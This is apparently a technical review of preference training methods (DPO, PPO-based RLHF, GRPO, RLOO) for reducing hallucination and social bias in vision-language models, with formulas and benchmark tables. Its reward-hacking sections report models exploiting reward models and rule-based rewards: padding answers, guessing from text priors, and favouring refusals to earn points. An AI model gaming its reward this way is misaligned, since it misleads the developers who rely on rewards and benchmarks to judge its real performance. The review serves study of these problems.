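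The gains from training for gender balance didn't carry over to race bias, which was 0.50 after training. Training VILA-U to describe the balanced images instead of generating them lowered gender bias only from 0.89 to 0.83. Liu and colleagues also found that Janus often declined to name a gender when asked about an occupation and given a blank image, yet its generated images had a gender bias of 0.87. A model's answers about people are therefore a poor guide to the people it draws, and the reverse may also be true.

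### Preference training for CLIP

Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, applied DPO and related losses to CLIP, which matches images with captions but doesn't write text. They treat the choice of a caption from a fixed list as the model's answer, with the desired caption as the chosen one and the biased caption as the rejected one. If only the image encoder changes, the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss becomes

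$$\frac{1}{\tau}\big(I_\theta(m)-I_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)\big)^{\top}\big(T(y_w)-T(y_l)\big)$$

where $I$ and $T$ turn images and captions into vectors and $\tau$ is a fixed scale. Training moves each image's vector towards the chosen caption and away from the rejected one. To control gender bias, the researchers train a linear transformation of the vectors and then adjust how strongly it passes on information about gender.

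LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, so such a change could affect a chat model. It might not help much, because Liu and colleagues traced most of the bias in VILA-U's images to its language model. An encoder that passed on less information about gender would also make it harder for a chat model to tell a user whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Neither paper tests a chat model's descriptions of people.

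### Methods that don't use preference pairs

Other researchers have reduced social bias in chat models with supervised fine-tuning. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, generated 60,000 images of people who varied in gender, age and race, each labelled with one of 18 concepts, such as "compassionate", "belligerent" or "good student". They measure bias with a quantity called skew:

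$$\mathrm{Skew}=\log\frac{\text{group's share of the images to which the model gives a label}}{\text{group's share of the images that should have it}}$$

If women make up half of the nurses in the photographs but 80% of the people the model calls nurses, the skew is $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.47$ for women and $\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.92$ for men. A fair model has a skew of zero for every group.

Their training method gives more weight to images that contradict the model's stereotypes. It multiplies the loss for each image by $e^{-\mathrm{Skew}}$, using the largest skew among the person's gender, age and race. In the nurse example, if gender has the largest skew, an image of a female nurse would get a weight of 0.63 and one of a male nurse would get 2.5. The method also shows the model the neglected cases more often.

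The researchers recorded the lowest skew for each concept on FairFace, a collection of real faces, and averaged the results. For LLaVA-7B, the average was −2.88 before training, which means the most neglected group typically received a label about 6% as often as it should have. Plain fine-tuning on the same images raised this to 36%, and the weighted version raised it to 42%. The weighting mattered more for Qwen-VL-7B, where the corresponding figures were 20%, 25% and 46%. Scores on three general tests changed little; for example, LLaVA-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.5% to 78.2%.

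However, the test measures fairness oddly. The model must decide "based on the race, gender, and age of the face" whether a person is, for example, pleasant or belligerent. A model that calls people of every group belligerent at the same rate gets a perfect score, though the best answer would be that a face doesn't show such traits. Developers could make that refusal the chosen answer in preference pairs.

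Cheng and colleagues compared their method with plain fine-tuning and an adapted anti-hallucination method. Neither this comparison nor Liu and colleagues' comparison for generated images included DPO, so neither study shows whether preference pairs would have worked better. Other methods don't change the model's weights. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) edits the signals that pass between the model's layers, and *DSO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to learn how to shift them.

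### Does the bias move from the reward model to the judge?

Dropping the reward model doesn't remove biased preferences from the data. Suppose that a judge compares "nurse" and "doctor" for photographs of women in scrubs and, with no evidence either way, prefers "nurse" in 60% of cases. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. With $\beta=0.1$, the best model multiplies the odds of "nurse" by

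$$e^{0.41/0.1}\approx\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10}\approx58$$

If the reference model gave each answer equal probability, the trained model would output "nurse" 98% of the time at the optimum. Training usually stops well short of this optimum but moves the model towards it. RLHF with the same labels and $\beta$ has the same optimum, so it would amplify the judge's bias just as much.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes favour a stereotype. Random mistakes weaken the preferences for every group alike, but if the same number of mistakes all favour a stereotype about one group, training will amplify it. In the disability study, the judge agreed with human annotators about unsupported guesses on 90% of the captions and about stereotypes on 96%. But the annotators checked only 120 captions, all about vision impairment, and in one case they recognised a subtle stereotype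 that the judge had missed. The judge may be less reliable for the other eight kinds of disability.

A separate reward model can add errors of its own, for example when it scores answers unlike any in its training data. But developers can also inspect it before the language model changes. They can test it on the two photographs that differ only in gender and compare how much higher it scores "doctor" than "nurse" for each. They have to compare these differences because the scores for different images can differ by an arbitrary constant. With DPO, they can run the same test on the judge before training, or measure the implicit rewards afterwards. If the labels came from people, testing before training is harder, because developers have to ask the annotators about both photographs, or different annotators about each, often enough to separate bias from ordinary disagreement.

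## How does reinforcement learning with a reward model work on images?

In 2023, Sun and colleagues used a reward model to train LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They called their method Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), and Yu and colleagues list it as the first RLHF algorithm for multimodal models. Fact-RLHF follows the three stages that Ouyang and colleagues used for text. Images make this harder because the reward model has to recognise what is in the picture, and it can make the same mistakes as the model it should correct.

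### From 10,000 comparisons to a trained model

Sun and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on 98,000 of LLaVA's conversations and about 122,000 yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions from human-annotated datasets. The new data alone raised the smaller model's F1 on POPE from 76.0% to 82.7%. Comparing LLaVA-RLHF with this fine-tuned model, rather than with the original LLaVA, shows what reinforcement learning added.

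Crowdworkers then compared 10,000 pairs of answers for $3,000. The researchers told them to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to choose the more helpful one only if the two tied. The preferred answer could still contain errors. In one example the researchers gave the workers, both descriptions of a busy street were partly wrong, and the preferred one mentioned an umbrella that nobody was holding.

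The reward model started from the 13-billion-parameter fine-tuned model. The workers put honesty before helpfulness, but the reward model gives a single score for both, so its design does not guarantee the same priority. The researchers left a separate honesty score to future work.

The last stage used PPO on 72,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Training went through the prompts four times, in about 500 steps of 512 answers each. The value network started as a copy of the 13-billion-parameter reward model, so training even the 7-billion-parameter model required two additional networks of that larger size.

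### Reward hacking

Images bring a particular risk of reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. If the fine-tuned model mistakes a bag for a dog, the reward model, which started as a copy of it, may make the same mistake and fail to penalise the error. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the language model's new answers. Plain RLHF also produced longer answers, which tend to contain more hallucinations.

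Their main remedy was to give the reward model written facts about the picture. For COCO photographs, these were five human-written captions. For one set of multiple-choice questions, they were three human explanations of the answer. The reward model received this text both when it learned from the comparisons and when it scored new answers, but the language model never received it.

The car park photograph shows how this could help. Suppose the model sometimes writes "Two people load a suitcase into a black car while a dog waits on the back seat" and sometimes the same sentence without the dog. The plain reward model gets only the image, the question and the answer. If it can't detect whether there is a dog on the back seat, it may give the more detailed sentence a score of 1.2, against 0.9 for the correct one. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best model under this reward multiplies the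 odds of the dog sentence by $e^{0.3/0.1}\approx20$, so training would reinforce the hallucination.

The caption-aided reward model also receives five similar captions, such as "People pack their luggage into a car in an underground car park". None mentions a dog, so the model might score the dog sentence 0.4 and the correct one 1.0, which would divide the odds of the dog sentence by $e^{6}\approx400$. But captions are short. If none mentions the backpack on the ground, the reward model may also give a lower score to an answer that correctly mentions it, and it could miss a wrong colour for the suitcase.

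When the right answer was known, a program added 2 points for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The paper calls this a correctness penalty, and subtracting 2 points for wrong answers instead would have the same effect. Unfinished answers lost 8 points.

The length penalty depended on the type of question. For an answer of $n$ tokens, it changed the reward by

$$c\cdot\frac{n}{896},\qquad c=\begin{cases}-10 & \text{general questions}\\ -40 & \text{detailed descriptions}\\ +2.5 & \text{complex reasoning}\end{cases}$$

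A hundred extra tokens in a detailed description lowered the reward by about 4.5 points. To offset that, the reward model would have to assign a 99% probability that people preferred the longer description. On reasoning questions, the length adjustment slightly raised the reward for longer answers.

### Results for LLaVA-RLHF

The largest gains were on LLaVA-Bench, a different set of questions from LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild. GPT-4 rates each answer relative to one written by a text-only GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 86.3 to 94.1, and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 85.2 to 95.6.

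Nearly two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from complex reasoning questions, where its score rose from 95.0 to 109.5. Conversation and description scores each rose by about 4 points. Reasoning was also the only category in which the length term favoured longer answers. Sun and colleagues note that automated judges may score longer answers higher, so part of the gain may come from length.

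The evidence on hallucination is weaker. On MMHal-Bench, the smaller model's average rating rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 67% to 68%. The larger model's hallucination rate rose slightly too. The smaller model's higher rating must therefore have come mostly from more informative answers.

The researchers also trained the smaller model with different reward models.

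| Training | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench rating | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

The larger reward model accounted for most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench but didn't change the MMHal-Bench rating. Only Fact-RLHF improved that rating, and with 96 questions the improvement could be chance. Fact-RLHF also recovered most of what plain RLHF had lost on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability. The paper doesn't test the captions and the penalties separately, so we can't tell which helped.

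Using the reward model only to filter training data barely helped. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 30% to 70% of LLaVA's examples and fine-tuned on the rest, LLaVA-Bench scores rose by less than a point and MMHal-Bench scores hardly changed. They suggest that filtering fails because the model never learns which of its own answers are wrong.

### How well newer reward models detect hallucination

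*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of later reward model. A discriminative model, like Sun and colleagues', outputs a score directly, so it is fast but gives no reasons. A generative model writes an assessment before its verdict, which makes it slower but easier to check.

Both kinds of reward model can be tested on pairs with known labels. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,250 such pairs in *VL-RewardBench*, 749 of them about hallucination. They took the hallucination pairs from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, kept only those that four small models had all misjudged, and checked the labels by hand. The table shows accuracy on the hallucination pairs. Its last row comes from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

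| Judge or reward model | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General model | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | General model | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | Generative | 38.3% |
| UnifiedReward-Think-7B | Generative | 72.5% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward-7B | Discriminative | 50.5% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward-7B | Discriminative | 65.3% |
| VL-MDR-7B | Discriminative | 75.2% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward-7B | Discriminative | 79.8% |
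| Linear scorer on Qwen3-VL-32B | Discriminative | 81.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Small general models score far below that because the benchmark consists of pairs that models like them got wrong. Gemini models already exceeded 95% on randomly chosen pairs in 2024, so an accuracy of 80% here doesn't mean that a reward model misjudges one in five ordinary pairs. The difference between the two best scores is within the margin of error.

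Training a model to judge makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues built VL-MDR on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 21.8% without that training. VL-MDR predicts which of 21 aspects matter for a question, such as object location or counting, then combines the answer's scores on the top three. Its result may be somewhat inflated, because its 321,000 training pairs come partly from RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, which also supplied pairs for the benchmark.

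Li, Fan and colleagues trained the linear scorer without human preferences. They took captions from the web and changed a fact in each, for example turning a red fence into a blue one. They then trained a single layer of weights to score the original caption higher, leaving the rest of Qwen3-VL unchanged. In the 2-billion-parameter version, training only these 2,048 weights raised accuracy on the hallucination pairs from 59.8% to 76.2%. The model evidently already contained much of the information needed to detect these errors.

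General models have also become better judges. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (April 2026), Yu, Hong and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 scored 78.3% overall on VL-RewardBench and Claude 4.6 Opus scored 74.4%. They also had strong models write a checklist of facts and requirements for each image and question. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5% with these checklists. Like Sun and colleagues' captions, the checklists gave the judge information it would otherwise have had to work out from the picture.

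However, a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee a useful reward model. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two scorers on different halves of the same kind of data. Their accuracy was almost equal on the main categories of *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a set of 5,150 expert-labelled comparisons, but differed by 6.4 points on the hallucination pairs. Benchmark accuracy also didn't predict which scorer would pick the best of 16 answers from a model. Li, Wei and colleagues had found a strong correlation in a similar test, but they used exam questions and only six judges.

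### GRPO and rewards computed by rule

Much recent reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without PPO's value network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar R$:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model answers "How many suitcases are there?" four times and is right once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A variant called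 DAPO skips such groups.

The rewards can come from a reward model or a rule. If they come from a reward model, subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constant in its scores for each prompt. GRPO can do without a reward model only when a rule can supply the rewards, although *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as making a reward model unnecessary.

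A typical rule checks whether the final answer matches a known solution. *ASTERISM* (2026) calls training with such rules reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and notes that recent multimodal models often combine it with rewards from preference models. A rule needs no preference data and doesn't reward a wrong answer for being fluent, but it can score only questions with a known answer.

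Reinforcement learning can considerably reduce hallucination on questions about true and false claims. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, used DAPO to train models on such questions, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 82.6% on hallucinations that people spot easily and from 37.9% to 58.9% on those they often miss. The training and test questions came from the same dataset, so the gains may be smaller on other data.

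Pang and colleagues then increased the penalty for wrong answers to questions that people find hard to check, which raised accuracy on the harder group to 64.7%. GRPO's formula would have cancelled this change, because tripling the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers also triples the standard deviation $s$, leaving $A_i$ the same. They therefore subtracted the average but didn't divide by $s$.

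*ThinkWise* (2026) points out that when a rule checks only the final answer, a wrong answer gets the same reward whether it came from bad reasoning or from misreading the image. A right answer can also be a lucky guess from the language prior, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as a main form of reward hacking in multimodal models. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found that rule-based training made a model's reasoning contradict its answer more often. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) reports that adding rewards for consistency and grounding improved both the reasoning and the accuracy of the answers.

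Models can also exploit badly chosen rules. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest rule mostly rewarded the form of the answer and favoured refusals. The 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose, but a much larger model rated its answers almost a point lower out of 10 than before reinforcement learning and classified 42.6% of them as reward hacking. Rewarding keyword matches with a reference answer lowered this share to 25.5%.

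Yao and colleagues then added points for visual evidence. When a program checked the evidence by keyword, reward hacking rose to 27.7%, presumably because the model could earn points by naming objects without looking for them. Hacking also rose for the three larger models. In another experiment, on questions about charts, a multimodal model checked the evidence and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra visual checks help only if they are reliable. That is plausible, but the experiments used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

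### Scoring answers that nobody has compared

LLaVA-RLHF used 10,000 comparisons to train a reward model, which then scored about 250,000 new answers. If the language model stops describing dogs that aren't in the image during training but starts describing bicycles that aren't there, the reward model can penalise the new error even if no preference pair contained a bicycle.

The scores for new answers may be wrong, though. Jia, Zhang and Jiang found that reward models helped early in training but that the gains weakened as the language model's answers changed. Developers can collect new comparisons, which is expensive, or improve the reward model with information they already have. Sun and colleagues improved theirs by adding captions, using the same 10,000 comparisons with and without them.

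Because the reward model is separate, developers can also test and correct it without changing the language model. Li, Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write 16 captions for each picture and used their linear scorers to choose one. The scorers trained on altered web captions did not clearly reduce hallucination. The researchers then retrained a scorer on 3,462 pairs of Qwen3-VL's own right and wrong outputs, labelled by automatic checks. The share of captions that named an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower among those this scorer chose than among the model's default captions. But its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% for the earlier scorer of the same size. The researchers used CHAIR both to label the training captions and to measure hallucination, so the result mainly concerns the 80 kinds of object in COCO.

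*Grounding the Score* (2026) describes a method for correcting a reward model's scores while the model is in use. The method extracts visual evidence from the image once, compares it with the assumptions about the image in each step of an answer, and adjusts that step's score accordingly.

Some of these corrections address the reward model's errors in judging images, a problem that DPO on human-labelled pairs doesn't have. When a crowdworker looks at the back seat and rejects the sentence with the dog, DPO uses that judgement directly in the loss. In RLHF, the reward model has to learn from such judgements how to recognise an empty back seat in other photographs, and its mistakes are passed on to the language model in training.

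## Which method does better in direct comparisons?

Direct comparisons haven't shown that either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model is generally better at reducing hallucination. Most change the base model or the preference data as well as the algorithm. In the study with the best controls, either method can do better, depending on which two training runs one compares.

### RLHF-V against LLaVA-RLHF

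Yu and colleagues compared RLHF-V, which they trained with a weighted form of DPO, to LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues had trained with PPO and a reward model. Yu and colleagues used 1,400 corrected answers, while Sun and colleagues had collected 10,000 comparisons.

The table also includes Muffin, the model that RLHF-V started from. MHumanEval has 146 questions and description requests, and people marked the hallucinations in each answer. The first three columns give the percentage of answers with a hallucination. The last two give scores on the LLaVA-Bench questions that Sun and colleagues also used.

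| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench, conversation | LLaVA-Bench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 50.5 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 89.3 | 97.7 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 | 93.1 | 91.6 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1 | 72.6 | 65.6 | 93.8 | 111.4 |

RLHF-V hallucinated much less than LLaVA-RLHF on all three tests. LLaVA-RLHF did much better on reasoning questions, where RLHF-V scored below Muffin. But the two models differ in almost everything that could affect these scores.

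| | RLHF-V | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | DPO with extra weight on corrected words | PPO with a reward model |
| Language model | Vicuna 1.0, 13 billion parameters | Vicuna 1.5, 13 billion parameters |
| Vision encoder | BEiT-3 | CLIP |
| Human feedback | Corrections of wrong segments | Choices between two answers |
| Other training data | Questions from VQAv2 | Human-annotated questions and captions; 72,000 prompts for PPO |

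The paper's component tests show that these differences matter. Fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, with no preference pairs, lowered the number of MHumanEval answers with a hallucination from 109 to 95. The full method lowered it to 81, so half of the improvement may have come from supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone did not reduce invented objects, which appeared in 33.6% of Muffin's answers, 34.3% after fine-tuning on VQAv2 and 21.9% after the full method, so the preference training probably caused that reduction. Ordinary DPO, without the extra weight on corrected words, gave 84 answers with a hallucination, only three more than the weighted form.

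Yu and colleagues also trained their model on 2,200 comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF instead of their own corrections. It hallucinated about as often as when they trained it on only 200 corrections. Both versions used the same base model and algorithm, so the kind of feedback alone made a large difference.

The base model mattered too. Applying the same data and method to the original LLaVA cut the hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin on MHumanEval. If the LLaVA figure also comes from MHumanEval, its rate would have fallen from 80.8% to about 76%, still higher than LLaVA-RLHF's 72.6%. That gap wouldn't show that PPO is the better method, because LLaVA-RLHF also had a newer language model and more supervised training. One likely reason for the small gain is that the corrected answers came from Muffin, so they were close to on-policy for Muffin but not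 for LLaVA.

### Making the tests equal

Researchers also test their models in different ways, which is easier to fix. For the OPA-DPO paper, Yang and colleagues retested the released versions of competing methods wherever they could, and had every model pick the most probable token at each step. This removes differences in how the models generate answers, but not in how they were trained.

Even under equal test conditions, a model can score better just because it has become more cautious. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) compares four preference-trained models with their shared base model. For POPE, it adds a constant to the base model's preference for "yes" over "no", so that the base model says "yes" as often as the trained one. After this adjustment, each trained model's accuracy was within 0.79 points of the base model's on all three POPE variants, and its answers matched the base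 model's on 94.1% to 99.4% of the questions. Nearly all the difference in POPE accuracy between these models therefore came from how readily they say "yes".

The paper makes a similar correction for how early a model stops writing its descriptions. The gains from RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO did not differ significantly before this correction, but RLAIF-V kept the larger gain after it. Correcting for stopping can therefore change how methods rank, and it could also change a ranking of DPO and PPO. The comparison between RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF does not make this correction.

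### A controlled study with LLaVA-1.6

Amirloo and colleagues removed the difference in base models. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO, with PPO and with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm called RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). In their version of RLOO, the model writes four answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares the reward $R_i$ of each answer with the average of the other three:

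$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

If one answer has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the good answer gets $A_i=1$ and each of the others gets −0.33. As in GRPO, training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and needs no value network.

PPO and RLOO both need a reward model, which caused the first difficulty. The researchers trained reward models based on LLaVA-1.6-7B and tested them on held-out pairs from three datasets. They also tested two ordinary multimodal models as judges by asking them which answer was better. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model ranked the chosen answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

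| Judge | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on POVID | 99 | 34 | 59 |
| Reward model trained on POVID and RLHF-V | 97 | 68 | 63 |
| Reward model trained on VLFeedback | 76 | 53 | 82 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, without reward training | 93 | 82 | 79 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, without reward training | 99 | 94 | 91 |

Like the LLaVA-1.5 version, the POVID reward model was almost perfect on POVID pairs and worse than chance on RLHF-V pairs. More surprisingly, the 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate overall before it was trained to score answers. Reward training on VLFeedback raised its accuracy on new VLFeedback pairs from 79% to 82%, but its accuracy on RLHF-V pairs was almost 30 points lower.

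When Amirloo and colleagues used a reward model trained on POVID pairs for reinforcement learning, the language model's answers collapsed with both PPO and RLOO. A reward model that can only detect GPT-4V's edits is of little use for scoring unedited answers. DPO on the same pairs did not cause a collapse. DPO therefore has the practical advantage that it can learn from a dataset too narrow to produce a usable reward model.

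Training was stable only when the reward model had been trained on VLFeedback, the largest and most varied of the datasets. The hallucination rating in the table again comes from MMHALBench-V.

| Algorithm | Preferences | Prompts | POPE | Hallucination rating | LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | MM-Vet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| DPO | POVID | POVID | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
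| PPO | VLFeedback | POVID | 87.54 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 40.51 | 67.19 |
| RLOO | VLFeedback | POVID | 87.17 | 2.72 | 78.72 | 42.25 | 64.57 |
| DPO | VLFeedback | VLFeedback | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 66.67 |

### How the choice of rows changes the verdict

Amirloo and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on POVID and concluded that reinforcement learning did not reliably beat the much simpler DPO. The two methods had nearly equal hallucination ratings, 3.09 and 3.07. PPO scored two points higher on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, but the untrained model's score on that test varies by almost as much within the paper. The clearest difference was in recall, which DPO raised by five points and PPO lowered by one, so DPO reached nearly the same hallucination rating with more complete descriptions.

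However, these two runs learned from different preference data. DPO used the POVID pairs, while PPO used only POVID's images and questions and took its rewards from a model trained on VLFeedback. The gap in recall may therefore come from the datasets.

Comparing PPO with DPO on VLFeedback is equally natural, because both then learn from the same preferences. PPO scores higher on POPE (87.54 against 81.84) and has a slightly better hallucination rating. DPO scores about ten points higher on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild and three points higher on MM-Vet. PPO is therefore the better choice for questions about objects, and DPO for a conversational assistant.

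This comparison isn't fair either, because the prompts differ. PPO used POVID's prompts, whose images come from the same collection as POPE's, while DPO used the more varied prompts in VLFeedback. The amount of training also matters. If DPO uses only 5,000 VLFeedback pairs, most of PPO's lead on POPE and most of DPO's lead on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild disappear.

Amirloo and colleagues noticed that PPO and RLOO changed the model in much the same directions as DPO on POVID, even though the reinforcement learning runs did not use POVID's answers. They suggest that the prompts and images strongly influence the outcome. The POPE scores fit this explanation, but recall does not, since it rose with DPO and fell with PPO and RLOO.

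A fairer test would train DPO on pairs of answers to POVID's prompts, ranked by the VLFeedback reward model that PPO used. Both methods would then use the same base model, prompts and source of preferences.

### Unequal tuning

Even with equal data, one method might win because it received more tuning. For DPO, Amirloo and colleagues list four learning rates, three learning rates for the projector, three training lengths, three batch sizes and four values of $\beta$, giving 432 possible combinations. They don't say how many they tried, but they report the best result for each method. For PPO and RLOO, they tried several values of $\beta$ but list only one setting for almost everything else.

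A wider search is more likely to find settings that suit the method, but its best run is also more likely to have scored well by luck, particularly on a test with 96 questions.

In the PPO and RLOO runs, models that reached a higher reward did no better on the benchmarks than models that stayed closer to the reference model, so optimising the same reward model more thoroughly might have helped little. In this study, one reward model with limited tuning did not beat well-tuned DPO, but a better reward model might.

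### DPO with new answers during training

Online DPO combines elements of PPO and ordinary DPO. The model writes new answers as it trains, as in PPO, but a judge only picks the better of two answers, and the model then learns from that pair using the ordinary DPO loss. Amirloo and colleagues used LLaVA-1.6-34B as the judge. In mixed DPO, each training example is equally likely to be an existing pair or a pair of new answers. All the runs below used POVID's prompts.

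| Method | Source of the preferences | POPE | Hallucination rating | LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | MM-Vet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | POVID pairs | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| Online DPO | 34B judge | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 | 68.45 |
| Online DPO | 7B judge | 86.54 | 2.72 | 81.55 | 40.73 | 67.40 |
| Mixed DPO | POVID pairs and 34B judge | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 42.80 | 74.53 |
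| PPO | 7B reward model | 87.54 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 40.51 | 67.19 |

Online DPO with the larger judge did better than ordinary DPO in open conversation but reduced hallucination less. Mixed DPO combined most of the advantages of both. The POVID pairs directly target hallucinations, while new answers probably preserve the model's general style.

On the RLHF-V data, online DPO alone reduced hallucination with a much smaller loss in conversational performance than ordinary DPO. Mixed DPO did slightly worse than online DPO on both, with a hallucination rating of 3.16 and a LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild score of 78.46.

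Online DPO is also more directly comparable to PPO than ordinary DPO is, because online DPO and PPO both learn from the model's new answers to the same prompts. With the 34-billion-parameter judge, online DPO did better than PPO in conversation and on MM-Vet, but PPO did better on the two hallucination tests. With the untrained 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, online DPO lost most of its lead, and its hallucination rating was no better than before training. So the quality of the judge affected the results about as much as the choice between online DPO and PPO.

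The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice between PPO and DPO. The researchers also tried IPO and SLiC, two other losses that train directly on preference pairs. On the POVID data, IPO scored 82.34 on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild and SLiC scored 81.99, both about four points higher than DPO. Their hallucination ratings were also slightly better than DPO's. PPO's two-point lead over DPO on the same benchmark therefore doesn't show that such a gain requires a reward model.

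### VIGIL against GRPO

In the more recent VIGIL paper (2026), Xiao and colleagues compare their method with GRPO, using accuracy on POPE questions as the reward. The base model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 2025. The first two rows of the table come from the paper's main results. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Training | POPE, adversarial | MMHal-Bench | MathVista |
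|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80.5 | 34.5 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.8 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
| VIGIL | 86.9 | 40.2 | 49.5 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that VIGIL is better for reducing hallucination, while GRPO is competitive in reasoning. They argue that GRPO rewards a correct answer even if the model guessed it from the text, and that VIGIL is designed to discourage such guessing.

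The experiment does not test a learned reward model, because a program can check POPE answers against the labels. The comparison between VIGIL and GRPO does not test plain DPO either, because VIGIL adds a comparison between seeing and blind states and harder rejected answers. In the table, GRPO beats plain DPO on all three tests, whereas the comparison with VIGIL seems to favour preference pairs.

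GRPO's lead over plain DPO is not strong evidence either. On POPE, the reward and the test measured the same thing, and the paper does not say whether the training questions differed from the test questions. On MMHal-Bench, which GRPO did not train for, its lead was only 0.7 points. The two methods also had different training signals, since DPO learned from 120,000 preference pairs that included charts and mathematics.

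GRPO with a POPE reward gives the model no direct feedback on long descriptions, where many hallucinations occur. A fair test of reward-based training would need a reward model that scores descriptions, preferably one trained on the same 120,000 pairs.

### DPO and answers outside its data

Most of the theoretical case against DPO comes from research on text. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that any model PPO can find through a reward model fitted to a set of preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss on those pairs. But some models that minimise the DPO loss give high probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data, and PPO would not choose those models.

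Their proof uses an example with three possible answers and one preference pair. The car park photograph can illustrate it. The chosen answer mentions only the people and the car, the rejected one adds a dog, and a third answer, which is not in the data, adds a bicycle that isn't there. Suppose the reference model gives the first two answers equal probability. If $a$ is the new probability of the chosen answer and $b$ that of the rejected one, the DPO loss is

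$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The probability of the bicycle answer does not appear in this formula. The loss only requires $b$ to be small relative to $a$, so these two trained models have the same loss, 0.490 with $\beta=0.1$:

| Answer | Reference model | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invented object (chosen) | 50% | 98.9% | 9.9% |
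| Invented dog (rejected) | 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Invented bicycle (not in the data) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90.0% |

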